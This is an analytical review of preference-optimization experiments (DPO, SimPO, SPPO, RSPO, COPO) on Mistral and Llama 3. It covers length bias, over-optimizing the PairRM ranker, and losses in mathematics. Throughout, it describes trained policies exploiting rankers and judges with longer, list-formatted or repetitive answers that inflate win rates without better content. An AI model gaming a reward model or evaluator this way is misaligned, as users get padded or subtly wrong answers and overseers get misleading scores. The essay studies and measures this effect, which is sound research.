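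The choice of loss made a much bigger difference. With identical labels, average length ranged from 1,784 to 3,245 characters, a wider gap than that between Snorkel's model and its starting point. The longest answers came from Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which drops DPO's reference model, compares the total log-probabilities of the two answers and adds supervised training on the chosen one. A long answer has a lower total log-probability because it has more tokens. Meng and colleagues argue that a loss based on totals therefore has to inflate the probability of long chosen answers. Their loss, SimPO, also has no reference model but uses the average log-probability per token.

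This can't be the whole explanation. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO in the same setting, its AlpacaEval answers got slightly shorter (2,067 characters), although its Arena-Hard answers got 26% longer. CPO's supervised term or the settings that worked best for each loss may also matter.

In the DPO row, one pass of training reached about the same LC win rate as Snorkel's three rounds, with answers two thirds as long. Snorkel's 5.3-point advantage in raw win rate disappears after correcting for length, so it seems to come almost entirely from longer answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the runs differed in other ways, including sampling temperature and amount of tuning.

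Snorkel's model also scored 4.4 points higher on Arena-Hard, but this is weaker independent confirmation of its gain if the benchmark favors long answers, as Meng and colleagues suggest it may. CPO had the best Arena-Hard score in the Mistral group despite an ordinary LC win rate.

SPPO's run with $K=2$ also suggests that the ranker alone doesn't determine how long a policy's answers become. PairRM still chose the best and worst of five answers. The only change was that the run estimated win rates by comparing those two answers with each other. The final answers averaged 1,961 characters instead of 2,163, and the length correction removed 17% of the raw gain instead of 30%, while the LC win rate hardly changed. Nobody repeated either run, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of this.

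### Holding length down over several rounds

One pass is a mild test because the feedback loop that Snorkel's team worried about needs several rounds. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* compares three rounds of iterative DPO with and without a length penalty, the R-DPO term with $\alpha=0.02$. The first round used answers from an existing dataset. In the next two, the policy wrote the answers, and Starling-RM-34B, a reward model 85 times the size of PairRM, labeled them. The first round had no penalty because the policy it produced wrote answers averaging about 2,000 characters, typical of the leaderboard's top models.

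| Policy | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5, start | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers grew to four times their original length, and some contained meaningless repetition. GPT-4 Turbo still preferred them to its own answers 57.6% of the time. So neither fresh answers from the policy in the second and third rounds nor a large reward model prevented the excessive growth in length.

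This pair of runs comes closer to a causal estimate than anything in the PairRM work. Length control removes 38% of the unpenalized run's raw gain by the first table's method, close to the figure for Snorkel. But holding length down during training removed only 7.3 of the 45.2 raw points, or 16%, and raised the LC win rate by five points. The policy apparently learned more of the reward model's other preferences once verbosity was no longer an easy way to lower the loss.

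The 16% can't be assumed to hold for Snorkel's model. The penalized answers were still about 50% longer than the starting model's, so the penalty did not remove all of the effect of length. PairRM is also a much weaker ranker. If its labels contain less information apart from surface features, a penalty might do more harm and less good. GSM8K accuracy still fell from 72.0% to 65.8% in the penalized run, so longer answers don't fully explain the drop in mathematics that several of these policies share.

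### What length is worth to the judge

The judge scores answers only after training, so it determines how much extra text changes the score but cannot directly make a policy verbose.

Hu and colleagues repeated each of GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times, and the win rate against the single copies fell below 50%. The win rate also fell when they told the model to add broad, unrelated details, but it rose when they asked for a detailed answer that covered every relevant aspect. They conclude that length helps mainly by adding information, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is. Entropy tends to rise with length whether or not the content is useful, so it only loosely measures what a reader would call information. The copying test doesn't depend on entropy, though, and it rules out the crudest version of length bias, a preference for longer text regardless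 of content.

In the same paper, Hu and colleagues raised win rates without any training by writing a short instruction that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. With it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.00% to 70.16%. GPT-3.5's rose from 15.47% to 29.89%, almost the same gain as Snorkel's model made over three rounds of DPO, from 14.72% to 30.22%. Snorkel's training may have added knowledge or skill, but the doubled raw win rate is not evidence that it did, because an instruction that cannot add either produced a similar gain.

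To separate the effect of length from other effects, Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer of similar length. This avoids AlpacaEval's regression, which relies on assumptions about how length affects the verdict. They used it to test Tülu 2, a family of open chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. DPO still improved the win rates when lengths matched, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval. This is the same pattern as in the first table, although these models were not trained on PairRM's labels.

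### Lists, formatting and tone

A policy can also gain by presenting the same content in a way the judge prefers, and the LC win rate corrects for this only where presentation correlates with length. Meng and colleagues give an example from AlpacaEval, a question about what language people speak in Argentina. GPT-4 Turbo answers in a single paragraph that they speak Spanish, in a variety called Rioplatense, plus some indigenous and immigrant languages. A Llama 3 policy trained with SimPO names the same variety, then gives a numbered list of its features, each with a label. Meng and colleagues consider the second answer better formatted and easier to read.

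The list is easier to read, but one item is partly wrong. It says Argentines use a "sh" sound for the letters c and z, when they use it for ll and y. A judge that rewards the layout and misses the error would score this as an improvement, and correcting for length would not fix that score. One hand-picked example can't show how often this happens.

PairRM's labels probably push models toward length and style, since on the GPTInst test it usually preferred a polished answer to the wrong question. Larger reward models have a similar weakness. *RM-Bench* (2024), which varies the style of correct and subtly incorrect answers, found that even leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy when style worked against the correct answer, slightly worse than guessing. AlpacaEval's judge can have the same bias, and answers tailored to the judge instead of the user can inflate scores.

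The share of the LC gains that came from style is harder to estimate. Reranking the starting model's answers with PairRM raised its LC win rate by 5.3 points, more than half of Snorkel's LC gain, without changing the model. PairRM must have been picking answers that the model could already write and that GPT-4 Turbo also preferred. Some would have been more accurate or more complete and others just better presented, but the win rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

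In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators published rankings based on a regression that controlled for length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Several models moved in the rankings, but length had a far larger effect than formatting. If GPT-4 Turbo resembles Arena's voters in this, formatting alone is unlikely to explain LC gains of nine to sixteen points. The analysis doesn't rule out an effect of tone, because it didn't measure how confident or friendly an answer sounds.

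## Did the models overfit the ranker?

If PairRM overrates some feature of an answer, the policy's answers will show more of that feature after each round of training on its labels. This may do little harm at first, because the answers also improve in ways that PairRM ranks correctly.

The sign of over-optimization is that PairRM's score rises while a score not used in training falls, with both measured after each round. If both scores rise, training is still working, and if both fall, something else has gone wrong, such as unstable training. Memorizing the training prompts is a separate problem that would raise PairRM's score on those prompts but not on new ones.

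### DPO, IPO and SPPO round by round

Wu and colleagues took both measurements for their DPO, IPO and SPPO runs on Mistral. For the first, they used PairRM to compare the finished policies' answers. In these comparisons, every method improved with each round. IPO beat DPO in all three rounds and overtook SPPO in the third.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, only SPPO's LC win rate rose in every round.

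| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate, DPO | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% |
| LC win rate, IPO | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% |
| Raw win rate, DPO | 14.72% | 20.44% | 24.46% | 23.39% |
| Raw win rate, IPO | 14.72% | 20.77% | 23.38% | 22.47% |

IPO fits the pattern of over-optimization from the second round and DPO from the third. IPO fell 3.7 points, about twice the sampling error of such a difference. DPO fell 1.9 points, about the same as the error, so its fall could be noise. The paper's text gives IPO's best LC win rate as 25.45%, but the paper's table has no IPO score that high.

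IPO's decline also depends on the length correction. Its third-round policy had a higher raw win rate than its first-round policy, and its answers were 63% longer. Calling the decline over-optimization therefore assumes the extra text was worth little to the reader. The raw win rates of both methods did fall between the second and third rounds, but only by about a point each.

The two measurements aren't fully comparable either. PairRM compared the policies with one another, while GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. A policy can beat its predecessor and still do worse than that predecessor against a third opponent. A cleaner test would have PairRM compare every policy's answers with the same GPT-4 Turbo answers.

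### PairRM also chose the settings

Wu and colleagues chose hyperparameters by PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. This protects against memorization but not against overfitting the ranker. It also makes PairRM's rising score unsurprising, since they selected for it.

Overfitting to PairRM may have hurt DPO and IPO more than SPPO, if their losses make PairRM's mistakes easier to exploit. But Meng and colleagues separately tuned a single DPO pass that reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.8%, higher than any of the three rounds in Wu and colleagues' DPO run. The decline in that run may therefore be due more to its settings than to DPO or PairRM.

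### Nine rounds of SPPO

Three rounds may have been too few for SPPO to decline. *RSPO* replicated SPPO with the default settings for nine rounds, again on Mistral with PairRM as the ranker.

| Round | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.38% | 27.43% | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.45% | 30.20% | 2,257 |
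| 5 | 27.93% | 30.11% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46% | 28.25% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94% | 28.26% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

The LC win rate peaked in the third round, where Wu and colleagues had stopped. It stayed within about a point of the peak until the sixth round and then dropped. By the ninth round, it was 4.7 points below the peak, and the policy's answers were 66% longer than in the third round. The raw win rate had fallen by only 1.2 points over the same six rounds, so most of the LC decline reflects longer answers that won no more often.

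*RSPO* attributes the decline to over-optimization, which is plausible but unproven, because the paper doesn't give the PairRM scores by round that are needed to test it. Some of the later decline could also come from memorizing the prompts, since there are only enough for three rounds without repeats and a nine-round run has to reuse them. Using fresh prompts in rounds four to nine would have separated the two causes.

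### Does a gain from reranking rule out over-optimization?

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not over-optimize, because best-of-16 reranking with PairRM still raised the third-round policy's LC win rate by 3.6 points. There is some mathematical support for this. Let $q(y)$ be an answer's quality and $r(y)$ its PairRM score, and suppose training could change the policy exactly in proportion to $e^{\epsilon r(y)}$, the form of update that SPPO aims for. At the start of such a step, average quality changes at the rate

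$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[q]\;\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(q,r).$$

If PairRM's scores and quality are positively correlated among the policy's own answers, a small step toward PairRM's preferences raises average quality. A gain from reranking is good evidence of this correlation.

But a round of training is a sizable, inexact step that changes the network's answers to every prompt, including in ways that none of the sampled pairs covered. Reranking 16 answers only returns ones that the policy already writes, and it shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8. PairRM can therefore be useful for choosing among 16 existing answers and still be a poor guide for another round of training.

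The nine-round run suggests that the models did overfit the ranker. Its third-round policy closely resembled Wu and colleagues' policy, so reranking would probably have improved it too. Six more rounds with the same ranker made the policy worse.

Reranking also can't show that training stopped at the right time. Suppose a policy's win rate is 30% after two rounds and 28% after three, and reranking lifts the third-round policy to 31%. PairRM can still pick out better responses to some extent, but the third round made the policy worse. Wu and colleagues could have checked their argument by reranking their third-round DPO and IPO policies, whose LC win rates had fallen. If reranking improved those policies too, the test could not detect over-optimization. They list no such results.

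### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The penalty that *RSPO* adds to SPPO's loss measures distance from the original starting model, not from the previous round's policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RSPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} + \lambda\,R(\pi_\theta,\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting model, $R$ is the distance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper compares several choices of $R$. The *reverse KL* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\mu)$, penalizes the policy for writing answers that the starting model would rarely write. The *forward KL* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\theta)$, penalizes it for abandoning answers that the starting model often writes. If the starting model gives half its answers as lists and half as paragraphs, and the policy switches entirely to lists, the reverse KL divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the forward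 KL divergence is infinite. The third choice, chi-squared divergence, penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than reverse KL does.

All the Mistral policies in the next table used PairRM and trained for three rounds. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap in wording, so a lower score means more varied answers.

| Penalty | LC win rate | Self-BLEU |
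|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.53% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 29.97% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.21% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.44% | 0.714 |

A gain of almost seven points is large, but it is the best result among several penalties and penalty strengths. Lowering the forward KL strength from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the LC win rate to 32.24%. On Llama 3, reverse KL alone raised the LC win rate from 38.77% to 43.66%, with answers 21% longer than SPPO's. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the gain was only 1.3 points.

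It is also unclear whether the penalty helped by preventing over-optimization. In the replication, SPPO peaked after three rounds, so there was not yet a decline to prevent. When *RSPO* used PairRM as an evaluator, the best penalized policy beat SPPO's in 57% of comparisons. If SPPO had been exploiting PairRM's mistakes and the penalty had stopped this, we would expect the penalized policy to score lower than SPPO's with PairRM and higher with GPT-4 Turbo. But it scored higher with both, which looks more like better training overall.

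ArmoRM, which was not used in training, gave almost the same average score to the best penalized policy (0.719) and SPPO (0.716). So the independent measures differ on how much the penalty improved the answers.

Longer runs provide better evidence for the over-optimization explanation. *RSPO* reports that a reverse KL penalty reduces the later decline in these runs, and the paper's toy game illustrates how that could work. The true optimum lies between the starting point and the optimum of an inaccurate preference model, so training passes close to the true optimum before moving on to the wrong one. A penalty for leaving the starting point can therefore stop the policy near the true optimum. If both optima were far away in the same direction, the penalty could stop the policy too early.

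The PairRM comparisons also suggest that SPPO may have held up for three rounds because it optimized PairRM's preferences less strongly than Snorkel's model or Meng and colleagues' SimPO policy did. The same penalized policy beat Snorkel's model in 55% of comparisons and tied with the SimPO policy, and SPPO did worse against it than either. The differences are small, though, and these are PairRM's results against a single opponent.

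### Lost mathematics and the learning rate

GSM8K uses neither PairRM nor GPT-4 Turbo, so it is a separate check. The next table also includes MT-Bench, for which Wu and colleagues list no IPO scores.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DPO | 41.93% | 40.33% | 39.95% | 32.30% |
| GSM8K, IPO | 41.93% | 43.75% | 39.20% | 37.45% |
| GSM8K, SPPO | 41.93% | 43.82% | 44.35% | 42.68% |
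| MT-Bench, DPO | 7.51 | 7.02 | 7.06 | 7.09 |
| MT-Bench, SPPO | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |

DPO lost 7.7 points on GSM8K in its third round alone, or about 100 problems, which is too many to be due to chance. SPPO's score stayed slightly above the starting model's throughout. The MT-Bench results don't fit the over-optimization pattern, because DPO's score dropped in the first round, when its AlpacaEval score was rising fastest, and then rose slightly. SPPO's MT-Bench score also dropped at first, and Wu and colleagues aren't sure why.

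The GSM8K losses could come from overfitting PairRM, which ranks mathematical answers poorly. But a policy can also lose skills because training changes it too much, regardless of the labels. The learning rate has a large effect on this. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and tested the policies without worked examples.

| Learning rate | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
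|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the policy made two thirds of its gain in LC win rate and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling the rate added another 9.1 points of LC win rate but lowered the GSM8K score by 19.6 points. The 53.7% score matches that of the policy Meng and colleagues trained on ArmoRM's labels, so PairRM's mistakes cannot explain the policy's losses.

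Some of this drop may have occurred because the policy became worse at answering without examples, while keeping most of what it knew. On MMLU with five worked examples, the same policy scored 66.5%, close to the starting model's 67.1%. The GSM8K loss is harder to explain this way, because accuracy fell from 68.7% to 55.7% even with five worked examples.

Meng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on the same prompts with labels from either ranker. The GSM8K scores below are from the version with five worked examples.

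| Loss | PairRM's labels | ArmoRM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| R-DPO | 43.9% | 53.0% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| SimPO | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| KTO | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| IPO | 58.2% | 56.3% |
| CPO | 67.4% | 67.8% |

ArmoRM is far better than PairRM at distinguishing correct mathematics from incorrect, yet about three quarters of DPO's decline in mathematics performance remained after switching to ArmoRM. KTO recovered most of its decline, while IPO did slightly worse than with PairRM. CPO declined very little with either ranker, probably because of its supervised term. Adding a similar term to SimPO raised its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, but its LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. PairRM's labels therefore explain some of the damage to mathematics, but the loss function and learning rate appear to matter more.

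SPPO's Llama 3 run fits this account. After three rounds on PairRM's labels, its GSM8K score had dropped only from 75.9% to 74.9%. Wu and colleagues list a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, with a warm-up over the first tenth of a planned 18 passes through the data. In each round, they kept the policy from the end of the first pass. If the schedule ran as listed, the learning rate had reached only about $2.8\times10^{-7}$ by then, well below the lowest rate in Meng and colleagues' experiment.

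A lower learning rate isn't always necessary. Meng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on ArmoRM's labels at rates from $6\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$. Its LC win rate rose from 51.1% to between 71.0% and 72.4%, and its GSM8K score never fell below its initial 87.4%. They don't know why such training damages Llama 3 but not Gemma 2, but the difference shows that a drop on GSM8K can depend on the starting model as well as on the ranker.

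## What changed when a stronger model replaced PairRM?

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM in their Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiments and reran all nine of their losses. The LC win rate rose for every loss, by 7.2 points on average. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the ranker, because the starting model, the source of the prompts and the benchmark stayed the same.

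ArmoRM is twenty times PairRM's size and was far more accurate on RewardBench. It rates each answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and combines the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt.

The training recipe was the same as in the Mistral experiments. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the ranker picked the best and worst of five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Llama 3 then trained on these pairs for a single pass, so the ranker could influence the policy only through its choice of answers.

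### How SimPO's loss works

SimPO had the highest LC win rate with both rankers. Its loss has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

As before, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The new constant $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen answer should lead the rejected one.

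In the earlier DPO example, the chosen answer started with a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one with −115. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 230, the chosen answer has the higher average log-probability per token, −0.40 against −0.50, even though the rejected answer is more likely as a whole. With $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1.4$, the settings for PairRM's labels, the argument of $\sigma$ is $2.5\times0.10-1.4=-1.15$ and the loss is 1.43. The pair's gradient weight drops to one half when the per-token lead reaches $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.56, where the chosen answer's tokens are on average about 1.75 times as probable as the rejected answer's.

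SimPO trains directly on an answer's average log-probability. The argument for this design is that a chat model generates text from its own probabilities, without consulting a reference model. DPO only requires the policy to favor the preferred answer more than the reference does. In one of Meng and colleagues' DPO runs, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

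The main objection is that nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. They rely on a small learning rate and varied prompts to prevent this, and they saw no collapse in properly tuned runs.

Most of SimPO's benefit seems to come from the averaging. On Mistral with PairRM's labels, removing the averaging lowered the LC win rate from 32.1% to 19.1%, while setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered it only to 30.9%, a difference within sampling error. Adding a margin to DPO in the same setting lowered its win rate from 26.8% to 23.0%. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the margin DPO already has for each pair, which comes from how the reference model ranks the two answers.

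### Nine losses with both sets of labels

The RRHF, SLiC-HF and ORPO losses are new here. Like CPO, each adds supervised training on the chosen answer to a term that compares the two answers. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for PairRM's labels and the second for ArmoRM's.

| Loss | LC win rate | LC change | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7% → 53.7% | +9.0 | 40.5% → 47.5% | 33.8 → 36.5 | 1,825 → 1,777 |
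| DPO | 40.3% → 48.2% | +7.9 | 37.9% → 47.5% | 32.6 → 35.2 | 1,883 → 2,000 |
| R-DPO | 41.1% → 48.0% | +6.9 | 37.8% → 45.8% | 33.1 → 35.1 | 1,854 → 1,933 |
| IPO | 35.6% → 46.8% | +11.2 | 35.6% → 42.4% | 30.5 → 36.6 | 1,983 → 1,830 |
| ORPO | 28.5% → 38.1% | +9.6 | 27.4% → 33.8% | 25.8 → 28.2 | 1,888 → 1,803 |
| RRHF | 31.3% → 37.9% | +6.6 | 28.4% → 31.6% | 26.5 → 28.8 | 1,805 → 1,700 |
| CPO | 28.9% → 34.1% | +5.2 | 32.2% → 36.4% | 28.8 → 30.9 | 2,166 → 2,086 |
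| KTO | 33.1% → 34.1% | +1.0 | 31.8% → 32.1% | 26.4 → 27.3 | 1,909 → 1,878 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% → 33.9% | +7.0 | 27.5% → 32.5% | 26.2 → 29.3 | 1,977 → 1,938 |

The starting model had an LC win rate of 26.0%. Training raised it by an average of 8.5 points with PairRM's labels and 15.6 points with ArmoRM's. The difference between two scores has a sampling error of about two points, and only KTO's score changed by less than that when ArmoRM replaced PairRM. The nine results are not independent, however, because all nine losses used the same training labels and test prompts, so a quirk in either would affect every result.

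Longer answers don't explain the improvement. Seven of the nine policies produced shorter answers when trained on ArmoRM's labels, and the average gain in length-controlled win rate was larger than the average raw gain of 5.6 points. DPO and R-DPO are the exceptions. DPO's answers grew by 6%, and its win rate rose by 9.6 points raw and 7.9 points with length control.

The effect is much smaller on Arena-Hard, where scores rose by an average of 2.7 points. Seven of the nine individual changes are within the margin of error. Training on PairRM's labels had already raised the average Arena-Hard score by 7.0 points, so ArmoRM increased the gain by about two fifths. On AlpacaEval, it nearly doubled the LC gain. Performance on Arena-Hard's technical prompts may depend more on what the policy already knows, which choosing better among its own answers can't change. It's also possible that ArmoRM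 is especially good at picking the kind of answer that does well on AlpacaEval's simpler prompts.

When ArmoRM replaced PairRM, the raw win rates of DPO and SimPO became equal, which supports Meng and colleagues' conclusion that better data makes the choice of loss less important. But across all nine losses, the gap between the best and worst LC win rates grew slightly, from 17.8 to 19.8 points. SimPO with PairRM's labels also beat five of the other losses with ArmoRM's labels. In these experiments, replacing a poor loss would have helped more than replacing the ranker.

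### How much credit belongs to ArmoRM?

SimPO's settings changed along with its labels. For ArmoRM, Meng and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3. A pair's gradient weight shrinks as the chosen response's average log-probability per token pulls ahead of the rejected one's. The weight now falls to one half at a lead of 0.30 instead of 0.56, and drops much faster after that. At a lead of 0.50, it is 0.54 with the old settings and 0.12 with the new ones. Some of SimPO's nine-point gain may come from the new settings.

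The other eight losses gained 6.9 points on average, so SimPO's new settings don't explain why the overall effect is large. Meng and colleagues don't say whether they retuned these eight. If they kept the old settings, the comparison probably favors PairRM, because they chose those settings to work best with its labels. If they did retune, some of the gain could come from the second search for good settings. They also describe the new labels as the primary change, so there may have been smaller ones.

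It is harder to tell whether ArmoRM's labels were better or just closer to GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. Like PairRM, many open reward models of that period were trained partly on GPT-4's ratings, and a larger model can reproduce those ratings more closely.

Tests with known answers offer some independent support. On six tests of knowledge, commonsense reasoning and school mathematics, Meng and colleagues found that ArmoRM's labels gave a higher average than PairRM's for all nine training losses, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. For DPO, R-DPO and KTO, the whole improvement came from GSM8K. These tests mostly measure how much ability a policy kept during training, so the results indicate that ArmoRM's labels did less damage, but they don't show whether people prefer the resulting answers.

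Even this result has exceptions. On GSM8K, RRHF joined IPO in doing worse with ArmoRM's labels, scoring 58.7% against 66.1% with PairRM's.

### One pass against three rounds

Snorkel and SPPO both used three rounds of training so the policy could learn from its own improved answers. But on Mistral, a single pass of DPO by Meng and colleagues matched Snorkel's LC win rate and came within two points of SPPO's.

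The ArmoRM-labeled dataset that Meng and colleagues released has about 61,800 rows, according to Hugging Face, which is close to the 60,000 prompts in three iterative rounds of 20,000. The main difference in the data is that updated policies generate two thirds of the answers in an iterative run.

A similar comparison is possible with Llama 3. For iterative DPO, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds with PairRM. Unlike in Snorkel's recipe, the policy writes only one new answer per prompt, and PairRM ranks it alongside two existing answers from UltraFeedback.

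| Training of Llama 3 with PairRM's labels | Start | Final LC win rate | Gain | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass, Meng and colleagues | 26.0% | 40.3% | 14.3 | 1,883 |
| SimPO, one pass, Meng and colleagues | 26.0% | 44.7% | 18.7 | 1,825 |
| DPO, three rounds, Bai and colleagues | 22.9% | 33.2% | 10.3 | 1,930 |
| SPPO, three rounds, Wu and colleagues | 22.9% | 38.8% | 15.9 | 2,066 |

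The same model's starting scores differ by three points, perhaps because of the sampling temperature, so the gains are better to compare than the final scores. One pass of DPO gained more than three rounds of DPO and almost as much as three rounds of SPPO. One pass of SimPO gained the most.

Later rounds can still help. Bai and colleagues reached 33.2% with three rounds, but only 26.0% with a single pass of DPO on PairRM's best and worst of five answers. That single pass, which apparently also started from Llama 3, is nearly the recipe that gave Meng and colleagues 40.3%. So the recipe looks much better or much worse than iteration depending on who ran it. The 14-point gap between the two versions is larger than the effect of replacing the ranker for any of the nine losses.

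Improvement within an iterative run isn't conclusive either. SPPO's Llama 3 policy gained 7.0 points between its first and third rounds, but each round also used 20,000 new prompts. More prompts help even when the number of rounds is fixed. When Bai and colleagues cut the prompts to a fifth and still ran three rounds of DPO, the LC win rate fell from 33.2% to 28.2%.

Measuring what fresh answers add would require comparing two runs with the same prompts, loss and learning rate, one of which takes all its answers from the starting model. Until someone runs this comparison, the effect of the ranker is better established than the effect of iteration.

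### SPPO with larger rankers

Zhang and colleagues ran SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with rankers of 2 and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and their General Preference Model (GPM).

In the simplest form of GPM, the vector for an answer has two numbers. If answer $i$ has the vector $(a,b)$ and answer $j$ has $(c,d)$, the score for $i$ over $j$ is

$$s(i,j) = ad - bc.$$

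Swapping the answers changes only the sign of the score, so GPM doesn't have PairRM's problem with answer order. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the score becomes $a-c$, a difference between two rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Other vectors produce cycles. For example, three answers A, B and C could lie on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The score between two answers is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87, which means a 70% chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues use up to eight numbers per answer, which allows several such patterns at once.

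The next table compares their third-round SPPO policies with the policy Wu and colleagues trained with PairRM. The RewardBench column gives each ranker's average over the four main categories. GPM has a range because its score varies with the length of the vector.

| Ranker | RewardBench | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, 0.4B | 58% | 38.77% | 39.85% | 2,066 |
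| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 75% | 40.01% | 42.12% | 2,136 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 91% | 42.55% | 40.92% | 1,948 |
| GPM, 2B | 80–82% | 36.06% | 45.61% | 2,498 |
| GPM, 8B | 91–92% | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |

The PairRM row comes from another paper, but the comparison is more reasonable than most between papers. The two papers share two researchers, and the starting model scored 23.07% in one and 22.92% in the other.

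The larger Bradley-Terry model raised the LC win rate by 3.8 points over PairRM, about half the average effect Meng and colleagues saw. The smaller one is five times PairRM's size and far more accurate on RewardBench, but it added only 1.2 points, which could be noise. For SPPO, at least, much better rankers seem to have improved the policy only modestly.

RewardBench accuracy also did not predict which ranker of a given size would work better. The 2B GPM scored more than five points higher on RewardBench than the 2B Bradley-Terry model, but the policy trained with it had a length-controlled win rate four points lower. GPM's policies wrote longer answers, and their advantage disappeared after controlling for length.

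The same pattern appeared when Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs with General Preference Optimization (GPO), a variant of SPPO that bases each answer's target on its average score instead of its average win probability. Across both algorithms, both sizes and all three rounds, GPM had a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry in all twelve comparisons but a higher LC win rate in only two. They emphasize the raw win rates, but the LC figures suggest that much of GPM's advantage came from longer text.

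A stronger ranker didn't stop answers from growing much longer either. With the 8B GPM as the ranker, GPO's answers grew from 2,115 characters in the second round to 3,249 in the third, while the LC win rate fell from 40.8% to 39.0%. That fall is within sampling error, but the growth in length resembles that in the later rounds of the long SPPO run with PairRM.

### Stronger labels in a search for new answers

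Bai and colleagues provide a second case in which ArmoRM directly replaces PairRM. Their method, Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO), adds a bonus to iterative DPO for answers unlike those the policy has already produced. The idea comes from reinforcement learning in small environments, where a program can count its visits $N$ to each state and add a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which favors rarely visited states.

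A chat model almost never writes the same long answer twice, so an exact count would be useless. COPO instead estimates the count with a small neural network. Each time an answer enters the data, COPO draws a random list of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict that list from the language model's internal representation of the answer. If an answer appears $m$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $m$ lists, and the expected square of each entry in that average is $1/m$. The bonus is the square root of this value, so it falls from 1 after one appearance to $1/2$ after four. Because similar answers have similar representations, the network's output should also shrink for an answer that resembles earlier ones.

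With PairRM as the ranker, COPO's Llama 3 policy reached 35.5% after three rounds, compared with 33.2% for plain iterative DPO and 34.7% for SELM, an earlier method that steers the policy toward potentially high-reward answers. With ArmoRM, COPO reached 41.8% and SELM 39.2%, gains of 6.2 and 4.5 points. These gains are close to Meng and colleagues' average, even though two of the three answers in each ranking came from an existing dataset and the training ran for three rounds. ArmoRM's effect is therefore less likely to be specific to one training recipe.

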